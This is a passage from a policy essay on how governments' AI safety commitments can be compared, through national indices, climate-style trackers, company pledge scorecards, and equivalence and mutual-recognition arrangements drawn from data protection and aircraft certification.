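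One state's claim to a model can also keep another state from testing it. In September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Britain could do little, because its institute depends on developers' goodwill. The White House reversed its position a few weeks later, in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

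For each model, governments could name one lead state that must test it and let any other state test it too. This would keep most of the benefits of overlap. The company's home state is usually the best choice for lead because it can get access to the model earliest. For a modified model such as Composer 2, the lead would pass to the home state of the company that made the changes. If the home state has made no pledge or does not publish its test results, the states where people use the model would have to choose a lead among themselves.

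## Indices and trackers that rate governments

When governments' pledges have no common unit, outsiders can create one by giving each government a score, which lets them compare any two countries. A composite index is a single score that combines several indicators, such as how strictly a country tests models and how quickly its companies must report incidents. But the people who build the index choose the indicators and their weights, and those choices can determine which country ranks first.

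### How to build an index

Researchers usually build a composite index in four steps:

1. **Choose indicators**, such as an institute's budget or the deadline for reporting an incident.
2. **Scale them**, because budgets are in dollars and deadlines are in hours. A common formula is 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value).
3. **Weight them**, by deciding how much each indicator contributes to the total.
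4. **Combine them**, usually by taking a weighted average.

When an index scales budgets so that the lowest scores 0 and the highest scores 100, each score depends on which other countries are included. If three national safety institutes have yearly budgets of $10 million, $20 million and $80 million, they score 0, 14 and 100. If a fourth country then opens an institute with $160 million a year, the $80 million institute falls to 47 and the $20 million one to 7, although their budgets haven't changed. These scores therefore can't show whether a budget is large enough.

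The weights matter even more. The table gives scores out of 10 for three imaginary states on three indicators and shows three ways to combine those scores.

| State | Testing | Incident reporting | Institute capacity | Equal weights | Testing 60%, others 20% each | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5.0 | **6.6** | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5** |
| C | 3 | 8 | 6 | **5.7** | 4.6 | 3 |

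Each state comes first once, although the facts stay the same. If the other two indicators share the remaining weight equally, C leads A when testing counts for less than 40%, and A leads when it counts for more. B can't come first under any weighted average. A's and C's scores average 6, 5 and 5 on the three indicators, which matches or beats B on each, so at least one of the two always scores at least as high as B overall.

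An average lets a strong area make up for a weak one. This is reasonable if good tests catch most of the problems that incident reports would have revealed. Ranking by the weakest score makes more sense if a country needs all three protections and a failure in any of them could lead to disaster. A geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is a compromise. It lowers the rating of a state with uneven scores, but the weakest score doesn't determine the rating by itself. By this method, A gets 4.2, B 5.0 and C 5.2.

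The weights in an index are conversion rates. A researcher who gives testing and reporting equal weight has decided that a point of one is worth a point of the other. Nobody knows how much either reduces the danger, so the correct rate is unknown, which is the same problem that made the pledges hard to compare.

### Four AI indices

Several organisations publish indices of national AI policy, though none of the four below mainly measures AI safety pledges. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* announces the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), which measures how well governments protect human rights as AI spreads. The Government AI Readiness Index, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses how far governments can use AI to benefit the public (Iida, Rahim and colleagues,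 2026).

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) describes the AGILE Index as a comparison of laws, institutions and safeguards. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) compares the amount of AI activity in each country.

| Index | Countries | Indicators | Evidence | Part closest to the safety of advanced AI |
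|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI, 2026 | 135 | Three pillars and five dimensions | More than 68,000 data points, from a local expert in each country | Trust and Safety, one of the five dimensions |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | 195 | 69, in six pillars | Policy, economic and regulatory measures | Resilience, one of the six pillars |
| AGILE Index, 2025 | 40 | 43, in four pillars | Policy documents and other sources | No pillar of its own |
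| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | 36 in the 2024 edition | 42 in the 2024 edition | Counts of papers, patents, models, investments and laws | Papers on responsible AI |

The Vibrancy Tool has the least to do with safety. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) lists the 42 indicators in the tool's 2024 edition. Six concern responsible AI, and all six count submissions to academic conferences. Others cover notable models, investment and job advertisements. A country could therefore raise its score by building more powerful models without testing any of them.

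Oxford Insights' Resilience pillar covers preparation for new threats to national security as well as the social, economic and environmental effects of AI. Some of the underlying facts are useful and can't be seen in countries' total scores. For example, Iida and colleagues found that 13 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had promised in their AI strategies to monitor risks, but only four had included a detailed method for assessing them.

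GIRAI covers safety more broadly than the September call or the Paris Call. The Global Center on AI Governance criticizes governments for treating AI safety as a technical problem and neglecting harm to people. It found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries. This is reasonable to measure, but a government could score well on it without being able to tell whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

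### How far the rankings agree

The top tens of GIRAI and the Government AI Readiness Index share five countries: France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. Other countries can rank very differently in the two indices.

| Country | GIRAI score, 2026 | GIRAI rank | Government AI Readiness rank, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 74.66 | 1 | 10 |
| Italy | 72.71 | 2 | 25 |
| Ireland | 71.39 | 3 | 17 |
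| France | 70.32 | 4 | 2 |
| United States | 53.34 | Below 15 | 1 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 51.64 | Below 15 | 119 |
| South Korea | 47.69 | Below 15 | 5 |
| China | 43.58 | Below 15 | 8 |

As with measures of climate effort, a government can usually find a ranking that makes it look good. Kyrgyzstan comes second in Asia on GIRAI, ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China, but Oxford Insights ranks it more than 100 places below all three. The United States leads the Vibrancy Tool with 78.60, followed by China with 36.95 and India with 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. China also came second to the United States in a governance index that a research centre released at the World AI Conference in July, as China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) reported.

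Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, measured the disagreement using earlier editions of seven indices. A correlation of 1 means that two indices' scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. The average correlation across five of the indices was 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index and GIRAI lowered it to 0.33. The correlation between GIRAI and the Vibrancy Tool was −0.44, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

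Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the indices measure different things and include different countries. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, for example, but one index covers only 36 countries, so its lowest possible rank is 36th. However, when Levy Yeyati compared only the parts of the indices that measure innovation and research, the average correlation was still just 0.58, even though those parts are meant to measure roughly the same thing.

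Weights probably explain part of this. Stanford's Vibrancy Tool has default weights that users can change. Oxford Insights weighted everything equally in 2024, according to Puerta Pereira, but seems to have stopped doing so. A simple average of the six pillar scores in its 2025 edition would lift Denmark from 11th to 5th and drop China from 8th to 12th.

### Climate Action Tracker's common unit

Climate Action Tracker also rates governments, but it can connect its ratings to the climate. Two research organisations, Climate Analytics and the NewClimate Institute, run the tracker and place about 40 countries each in one of five categories, from compatible with 1.5°C of warming to "critically insufficient".

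The analysts first convert a country's pledge into tonnes of emissions in the target year, then compare it with two benchmarks. The first is how far emissions inside the country should fall, based on models of how the world could meet a temperature goal at the lowest cost. The second is the country's fair share of the global effort. A rich country's fair share is usually larger than the cuts it can cheaply make at home, so the analysts expect it to pay for cuts abroad as well. They also rate current policies separately from targets, so that a government doesn't get full credit for a promise it isn't carrying out.

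To estimate fair shares, the analysts collect studies that divide the effort by different principles, such as past emissions, wealth or equal emissions per person. Together, the studies give a range for each country. The analysts then find the point in the ranges at which all countries' emissions would add up to the right global total.

Suppose the world has two countries and must limit its emissions to 130 million tonnes (Mt). Studies put the rich country's fair emissions at 10–50 Mt and the poor country's at 80–160 Mt. If both countries go the same fraction p of the way up their ranges:

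(10 + 40p) + (80 + 80p) = 130, so p = 1/3

The rich country may then emit about 23 Mt and the poor one about 107 Mt. A pledge by the rich country to emit no more than 30 Mt would be insufficient, even though its limit in one of the studies was 50 Mt.

The tracker can also run the calculation in reverse, estimating how much the world would warm if every government were as ambitious as the one being rated. AI indices have no equivalent. If every government scored 80 on GIRAI, nobody could calculate the remaining chance of an AI catastrophe from those scores.

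The fairness ranges are the most disputed part of the method, because they depend on which studies the analysts include. If leaving out the most lenient study in the example shrank the rich country's range to 10–30 Mt, its limit would fall to 18 Mt and the poor country's would rise to 112 Mt. In 2021 Lavanya Rajamani and colleagues, some of whom worked on the tracker, argued that international environmental law rules out certain principles, including one that lets countries keep their current share of emissions. The same year, Kate Dooley and colleagues warned that researchers often present ethical choices about fair shares as if they were technical ones. Combining many studies doesn't remove those choices, since a principle may appear more often simply because more researchers have used it.

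Critics of a climate tracker can at least see how many tonnes are in dispute, and they can still accept its estimate of total emissions. Someone who rejects an AI index's weights has no total left to use.

### Scoring companies' promises

Outsiders have also tried to score AI companies' voluntary pledges. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies pledged to test their models by attacking them, protect their models' weights and publish plans for managing severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. After that deadline, a civil society project called the Seoul Commitment Tracker found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

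This is encouraging evidence that outsiders can score a promise that contains no number. The companies had promised to publish a document by a certain date, so anyone could check whether they had. The document's quality is harder to judge, and the line between "partly met" and "fell short" depends on the scorer.

Two ratings of AI companies from July 2025 show how far such judgements can differ. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade companies on safety, while the French group SaferAI scored their risk management. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and neither rated any company highly. But the institute gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, with 22% against 20%. The two groups used different criteria, so neither is necessarily wrong, but readers can learn little from a company's position in the middle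 of such a ranking.

Ratings based on public information can also miss measures that companies keep secret. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used only public information to score 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI got the highest overall score, 83%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. Some of those companies may have had good security but withheld the details to avoid helping thieves.

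*Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes an index of how far AI developers involve and answer to the public. The index likewise gives credit only for practices with verifiable evidence. This rule leaves scorers less room for personal judgement, but it rewards companies for publishing evidence of what they do as well as for doing it.

A tracker can check its own reliability by asking two people to score the same companies separately. Suppose each of them decides that six companies met a promise, four partly met it and six fell short, and that they agree on 12 of the 16. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about 5.5 companies, or 34%. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

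(0.75 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.62

The scorers' agreement is therefore about 62% of the way from chance to perfect. A low figure would suggest that the promise or the scoring rules were too vague, while a high one would show only that people read the promise the same way, not that it is useful.

### The end of Doing Business

The best-known cautionary example of a government ranking is the World Bank's *Doing Business*. Published from 2003, it eventually ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start a company, get a building permit and so on. Governments took the ranking seriously, and India's set a goal of reaching the top 50. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition, but the Bank based the country's score only on Delhi and Mumbai, so improvements elsewhere did not affect its rank.

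The ranking was also a poor guide to what companies experienced. In 2015 Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the times *Doing Business* gave for tasks such as getting a building permit with the times companies reported in surveys. They found almost no relationship. Many companies had found ways around rules that were strict on paper.

The World Bank paused its Doing Business report in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for four countries. When it corrected them, China fell from 78th to 85th place in the 2018 edition. The Bank abandoned the ranking in September 2021, after an outside law firm reported that the Bank's leaders had pressured staff to improve China's position. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive, rejected the firm's account of her role.

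AI indices can also reward governments for what they write down. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Oxford Insights gave Egypt, the UK, Serbia and Australia a perfect 100 for Policy Capacity. This category covers AI strategies, the resources behind them and international cooperation. Egypt and Serbia may well have good strategies, but the UK also has one of the world's strongest safety institutes, and identical scores hide any difference in these countries' ability to handle advanced AI.

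To address this, GIRAI also records whether governments carry out their policies. Its researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a policy was active. An index that counted only policies would have given full credit for the other 45%.

Levy Yeyati worries that governments "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies or opening showcase institutions. A safety institute would be an easy way to do this, since a government could announce one, give it a few staff and earn the points. But chasing a score isn't always harmful. If an index gave points for passing a shared exercise in finding dangerous models, a government could earn them only by building an institute able to pass.

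Rankings also look more precise than they are. Oxford Insights' 2025 index, first published in December 2025, ranked China 6th, South Korea 8th and the Philippines 49th (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*). Oxford Insights then found errors in its scores, and correcting them in January 2026 moved China to 8th, South Korea to 5th and the Philippines to 43rd.

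Comparisons over time can be even less reliable. China ranked 23rd in Oxford Insights' 2024 index, but in 2025 the company changed the index's central question and indicators. Iida and colleagues think China's current rank is probably too low, because outsiders can't see much of what its government does.

### Scores without a single winner

Index-makers can avoid false precision by telling readers which differences to ignore. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), for example, treats France's 88.8, the United States' 88.7 and Norway's 88.5 as effectively equal. Index-makers can also recalculate the ranking with many different weights and publish the range of places each country gets. In the imaginary example, A and C would each range from first to last, so readers would know not to make much of either result.

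The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) sorts countries into groups. According to Puerta Pereira, its researchers answer 12 questions about each country, giving 1 point for yes, half a point for partly and nothing for no. Grouping suits rough evidence better than a score with two decimal places, but half a point can still move a country into a different group.

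In 2024, the World Bank replaced *Doing Business* with *Business Ready*, which surveys companies about their experience as well as experts about the rules, and publishes separate scores without an overall ranking. The World Economic Forum similarly sees the real value of AI indices in revealing gaps and opportunities. A dashboard of separate indicators can show these without anyone having to decide how much testing should count relative to reporting.

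Dashboards, however, get less attention than rankings. A minister may ignore a table of 40 indicators but will hear about it if the country falls ten places. Journalists can also add up a dashboard's columns to make their own ranking. Rankings are useful because they put political pressure on governments, but it is hard to keep that pressure without the simplification that makes them misleading.

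A dashboard can still support firm conclusions if reviewers agree on minimum scores. If the minimum in the imaginary example were 4 on every indicator, B would pass, A would fail on incident reporting and C would fail on testing. Each failing government would know what to improve, and reviewers would not need to weight the indicators, though they would still have to justify the minimum.

Governments have begun to accept this kind of measurement for promises they have made. The OECD (2026) has published an index of how its members are implementing its Recommendation on AI, with 28 indicators in five policy areas. A similar table for the Paris Call could show which signatories have opened channels for whistleblowers, how many evaluations each has published and how many of those used the shared format. Collecting most of this information would take little expert judgement, and gaps in the table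 would also be informative.

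## Equivalence and mutual recognition

Governments can compare safety rules without a common unit. One authority studies a foreign law and decides whether it does the same job as its own, even if the two laws look different. The answer is yes, no, or yes with conditions, so neither law needs a score.

Suppose Britain and Japan each had a law on testing AI models. If Britain decided that Japan's law protected people as well as British law did, that would be a finding of equivalence, a judgement about rules. If Britain accepted a test report from Japan's institute instead of repeating the test, and Japan did the same for British reports, that would be mutual recognition. Officials could also draw up a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one law or standard with those of another. A crosswalk helps companies that must follow both, but it doesn't commit either government to accept anything.

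### Essential equivalence in data protection

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries, because companies could otherwise avoid European privacy rules by moving the data abroad. The European Commission can lift the restriction for a country by adopting an adequacy decision. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) describes the test as whether the country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to protection under EU law. An EU court confirmed in 2025 that the protection need not be identical (summarised in Clifford Chance, 2025).

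A decision goes through five steps:

1. The Commission examines the country's law and practice. It looks at privacy rules, but also at the powers of security services, people's access to the courts and the independence of the privacy regulator.
2. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives a non-binding opinion on a draft.
3. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft.
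4. The Commission adopts the decision, and companies can then send data to that country without extra safeguards.
5. The Commission monitors the country and reviews the decision at least every four years. It can suspend or repeal the decision if protection gets worse.

The EU's courts can also annul a decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has struck down two of the three arrangements the Commission has approved with the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found that American surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

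Under both Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, American companies promised to follow a list of privacy principles. A crosswalk between those principles and EU law would have missed the main problem, that US security agencies could obtain the data whatever the companies had promised. Safe Harbor was in place for 15 years before the EU's Court of Justice annulled it, so a power to withdraw a finding may not be used quickly.

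The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since 2023 and had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, and his appeal to the Court of Justice was still pending in November 2026.

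On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court raised a new doubt when it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the companies' promises, without giving a reason. The chair of the European Data Protection Board points out in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026) that independent supervision is a key element of adequacy, and that the European Commission's decision explicitly relied on the limits to dismissal that the court has now removed. The board asked the European Commission to assess the consequences.

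The privacy group noyb wants the Commission to withdraw the third arrangement. Its honorary chair, Max Schrems, brought the cases that ended the first two. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 references to the FTC in the decision. Duball reported that an American official who oversees the framework said at a conference in November that the FTC can still enforce the promises, and that complaints go through several other steps first. A European Commission official was similarly confident but said the assessment was continuing. Propp and Swire separately argue that the ruling does not undo the mechanism for complaints about surveillance.

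The American official makes a fair point about enforcement today, but that doesn't fully answer the board's question about independence. The framework remains valid unless the Commission or the court acts against it. Latombe's appeal may not settle the new question, because the General Court judged the decision by the law and facts of 2023. Schrems was drafting a separate challenge in August.

### Aircraft certificates and the 737 MAX

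The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have recognised each other's work under a single agreement since May 2011. Each accepts the other's findings that an aircraft meets the agreed standards. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* generally does not oblige either side to accept the other's standards. But the two sides first had to agree that their rules and procedures were "sufficiently compatible", so their mutual recognition rests on something close to a finding of equivalence.

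Boeing applies to the FAA for certification of a new design, and Airbus applies to EASA. The foreign authority then decides how much to check. EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes three levels of reliance:

- **Acceptance:** the first authority's approval is automatically valid on the other side of the Atlantic.
- **Streamlined validation:** the second authority issues its own approval without a technical review.
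- **Work plan:** the second authority reviews selected parts of the design, with more attention to the riskier ones.

When EASA validated the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, it concentrated on the main new features it knew about, such as the engines and cockpit displays. It paid too little attention to MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), this was because the system "was not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either new or critical.

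MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people. EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA, and then spent more than 20 months on an independent review that included its own flight tests. The review identified a wiring risk that could also have forced the nose down. Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect one kind of high-precision navigation, so EASA ran its own tests in a simulator. The results did not meet its regulatory objective, and it banned the aircraft from using that kind of navigation.

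The US Government Accountability Office found that the FAA and EASA had largely similar standards and certification activities for new airliners. Despite this similarity, EASA did not notice that the FAA and Boeing had missed something.

Before the crashes, the two authorities had been reducing their checks on each other's approvals. A list of amendments from EASA (2025) records one such reduction in June 2018, four months before the first crash but too late to explain what EASA missed in 2017. In January 2021 EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency had "stopped this trend" and would review more for itself, according to Bloomberg's *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*. AIN's *Dickson* (2021) reported that two members of the US Congress objected.

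Trust has since recovered. Ky's successor, Florian Guillermet, told Hepher and Plucinska of Reuters in March 2026 that the authorities were working "as trustful partners". In June they announced plans to streamline approvals for advanced aircraft (Ryan 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). The agreement survived because EASA could rely less on the FAA for a few years without withdrawing from the agreement. An adequacy decision is harder to adjust this way because companies can either use it to send data or they can't.

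### Benchmarks, access and withdrawal

Both arrangements needed a detailed benchmark, a way to see how the other side behaved in practice, and the power to stop relying on that side.

| Requirement | EU decisions on personal data | US–EU aviation agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed benchmark | EU privacy law and fundamental rights, as the courts interpret them | Technical standards, with published lists of significant differences |
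| Access to practice | Inquiries by the Commission, then regular reviews | Participation in each other's inspections, exchange of accident data and help with access to companies |
| Power to withdraw | The Commission can suspend or repeal a decision, and the courts can annul it | Immediate safety measures; suspension after 30 days' notice; termination after 60 |

The main weakness in both cases was limited access to information. The Commission can read American surveillance law, but it can see only some of what intelligence agencies do. EASA had a right to ask Boeing and the FAA detailed questions, but it did not know that it needed to ask them about MCAS. An authority that accepted a foreign AI test would likewise not know to ask about a new ability if the developer had not mentioned it and the testers had not looked for it.

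Recognizing a foreign regulator can also mean relying on the companies it oversees. The FAA lets manufacturers' staff carry out some certification work, and under the agreement EASA accepts their findings as if the FAA had made them. With AI, the chain could be longer. A government could accept a foreign regulator's decision that rests on an auditor's report, which in turn rests on tests the developer ran.

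### Recognition for AI in late 2026

Governments have written some recognition clauses for AI, but hardly any apply to tests of frontier models. The EU's AI Act has one for notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some high-risk AI systems before sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, a foreign organisation may do this work if the EU has an agreement with its country and the organisation either meets the EU's requirements for such bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. A recital to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* reproduces, supports mutual recognition of assessment results wherever the assessor is based.

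Article 39 of the EU AI Act would save developers some travel and paperwork, but it wouldn't recognise any foreign law, because the foreign organisation assessing their systems would still apply EU rules. It also doesn't cover frontier models as such, which the EU's AI Office supervises. The article has little practical effect yet, since the rules on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

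Crosswalks are more common. *Crosswalk Documents*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists several, which match the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with international standards and with documents from Singapore, Japan and South Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the first crosswalk with Singapore as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other.

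The matches can be loose. In the version from NIST (2023), the first American heading, on having policies for AI risk in place, corresponds to 17 entries in Singapore's AI Verify framework, spread over nine topics from transparency to fairness. A company could do everything in those entries and still lack a good overall policy. The South Korean crosswalk from NIST (2024) is more precise, because it links items in one direction only where a Korean item covers just part of a broader American one. A company that has met the Korean item has then done some, but perhaps not all, of what the American framework recommends.

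Some US state laws give legal effect to other regimes. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule on incident reporting whose requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow that rule then complies with California's incident reporting requirements. This is an equivalence test, but no federal rule seems to have passed it yet, and the clause doesn't cover foreign laws.

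Texas has a broader but weaker clause. Since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through an internal review has had a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. Singapore's AI Verify might qualify as such a framework, and NIST (2025) has a crosswalk between it and the NIST profile. A Texas court would still have to decide whether the crosswalk is evidence of compliance.

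The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is a common questionnaire about how developers of advanced AI follow the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. The OECD launched it in February 2025. It covers topics such as how developers identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. About 20 organisations published answers in the first round. Any government can use these answers as evidence instead of designing its own questionnaire. But developers describe their own practices, and the OECD does not certify that the descriptions are true. A government that accepted the answers as proof of compliance would be recognising a company's statement rather than another authority's finding.

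No two governments appear to have agreed to accept each other's tests of frontier models in place of their own. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to develop tests together, but each remains free to ignore the other's conclusions.

### Safety frameworks in California and the EU

California and the EU both expect the largest developers to write a safety framework, a document that explains how they will identify and limit severe risks. Suppose the EU had to decide whether California's law, SB 53, is equivalent to EU rules on this duty. The table uses the EU's voluntary Code of Practice as the benchmark.

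| Question | EU Code | California SB 53 | Equivalent by the EU's standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers write a framework and follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must they review it every year? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must they publish it? | A summary, where needed | Yes, but they may redact it | Yes; California generally asks for more |
| Must it cover harmful manipulation? | Yes | No | No |
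| Do officials receive the full text? | Yes | Not routinely | Contestable |
| Can officials challenge weak risk limits? | Yes, under the AI Act | Doubtful | Contestable |
| What is the maximum penalty? | 3% of global turnover | $1 million per violation | Contestable |

The first four judgements are easy because they depend only on the texts. Two lawyers with opposing views on AI policy would probably fill in those rows the same way.

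In other respects, whether the two regimes are equivalent depends on what the duty is for. If it is meant to let officials find weaknesses, they need the full text, and California falls short. If it is meant to make companies behave carefully because anyone can criticise them, California's public documents may work better than a confidential file in Brussels. A similar argument applies to risk limits, which developers choose for themselves in both places. California can penalise a developer that breaks its published framework, but probably not one that faithfully follows a lax framework. The EU has the stronger power on paper, but it has had enforcement powers only since August 2026 and may rarely use this power.

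For a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum European penalty is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the Californian maximum for one violation. A developer may still care more about a public lawsuit in its home state than about either penalty.

A sensible finding of equivalence would be conditional. The EU could accept a framework that complies with SB 53 if the developer added a section on manipulation and sent the full text to the AI Office. The finding would have to be provisional, since neither regime has run long enough to show how it works in practice. Essential equivalence in data protection requires such evidence, and two American arrangements failed partly because of this requirement.

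The result would change if California were the judge, because it would probably object that the EU lets developers publish only a summary, and the missing section on manipulation would not matter. Each regime could therefore fail to be equivalent to the other, even though neither is clearly weaker.

### Whose benchmark, and how many pairs

The choice of benchmark favours the state that makes the judgement, particularly if it has a large market. When the EU and Japan recognised each other's privacy laws in 2019, Japan adopted supplementary rules for data arriving from Europe, but the EU didn't have to change its law. A small country whose AI rules were better than the EU's in some respects might still have to copy the EU's in others.

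Trade politics can also influence the outcome. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to decertify all Canadian-built aircraft and impose a 50% tariff on them unless Canada approved business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. AP (2026) reported that Canada certified the last of these models on 23 February. The FAA had approved the models on the condition that Gulfstream prove by the end of the year that their fuel systems worked properly in icing conditions. Canada's regulator may have been about to approve the jets anyway, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to know.

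The EU's data decisions have faced a similar suspicion, because the Commission has approved three American arrangements and a great deal of trade depends on them. But independent judges could overrule the Commission. AI regulators would need some comparable protection, especially as a foreign government could threaten to restrict access to models or chips unless it received a favourable finding.

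Even an honest finding of equivalence doesn't show whether either set of rules is enough, since two countries with equally weak testing laws would be equivalent. Findings also don't add up to a global total. And even if country A accepts B's rules and B accepts C's, A might not accept C's. A and B may each accept rules that catch slightly fewer dangers than their own, but the combined shortfall may be too large for A.

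The number of equivalence findings also grows quickly with the number of jurisdictions. If each of n jurisdictions judges every other, they need n(n − 1) findings. The ten members of the international network of safety institutes would need 90, and each finding would need revising whenever a relevant law changed.

Defenders of the method can reply that AI needs far fewer pairwise findings than aviation or data protection, because only a few states host frontier developers. If m of n jurisdictions host them, and each jurisdiction judges only the other hosts, the number of findings is m(n − 1). With two hosts among ten jurisdictions, that is 18. Smaller states could also share the work by sending one joint team to examine each host's regulator. A handful of findings about the host states would do more to keep dangerous models out of circulation than dozens about states with no frontier developers.

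This is a strong reply as long as the group of hosts stays small, which is less certain as training becomes more efficient. It also means that the most important findings are those the United States and China reach about each other, which would be the hardest to get. Neither is likely to let the other inspect its testing, and at present they have little to compare. China's filing rules mainly concern forbidden content, while federal testing in the United States is formally voluntary. Neither country's rules are likely to protect people from dangerous models, and each government would probably conclude this about the other's.
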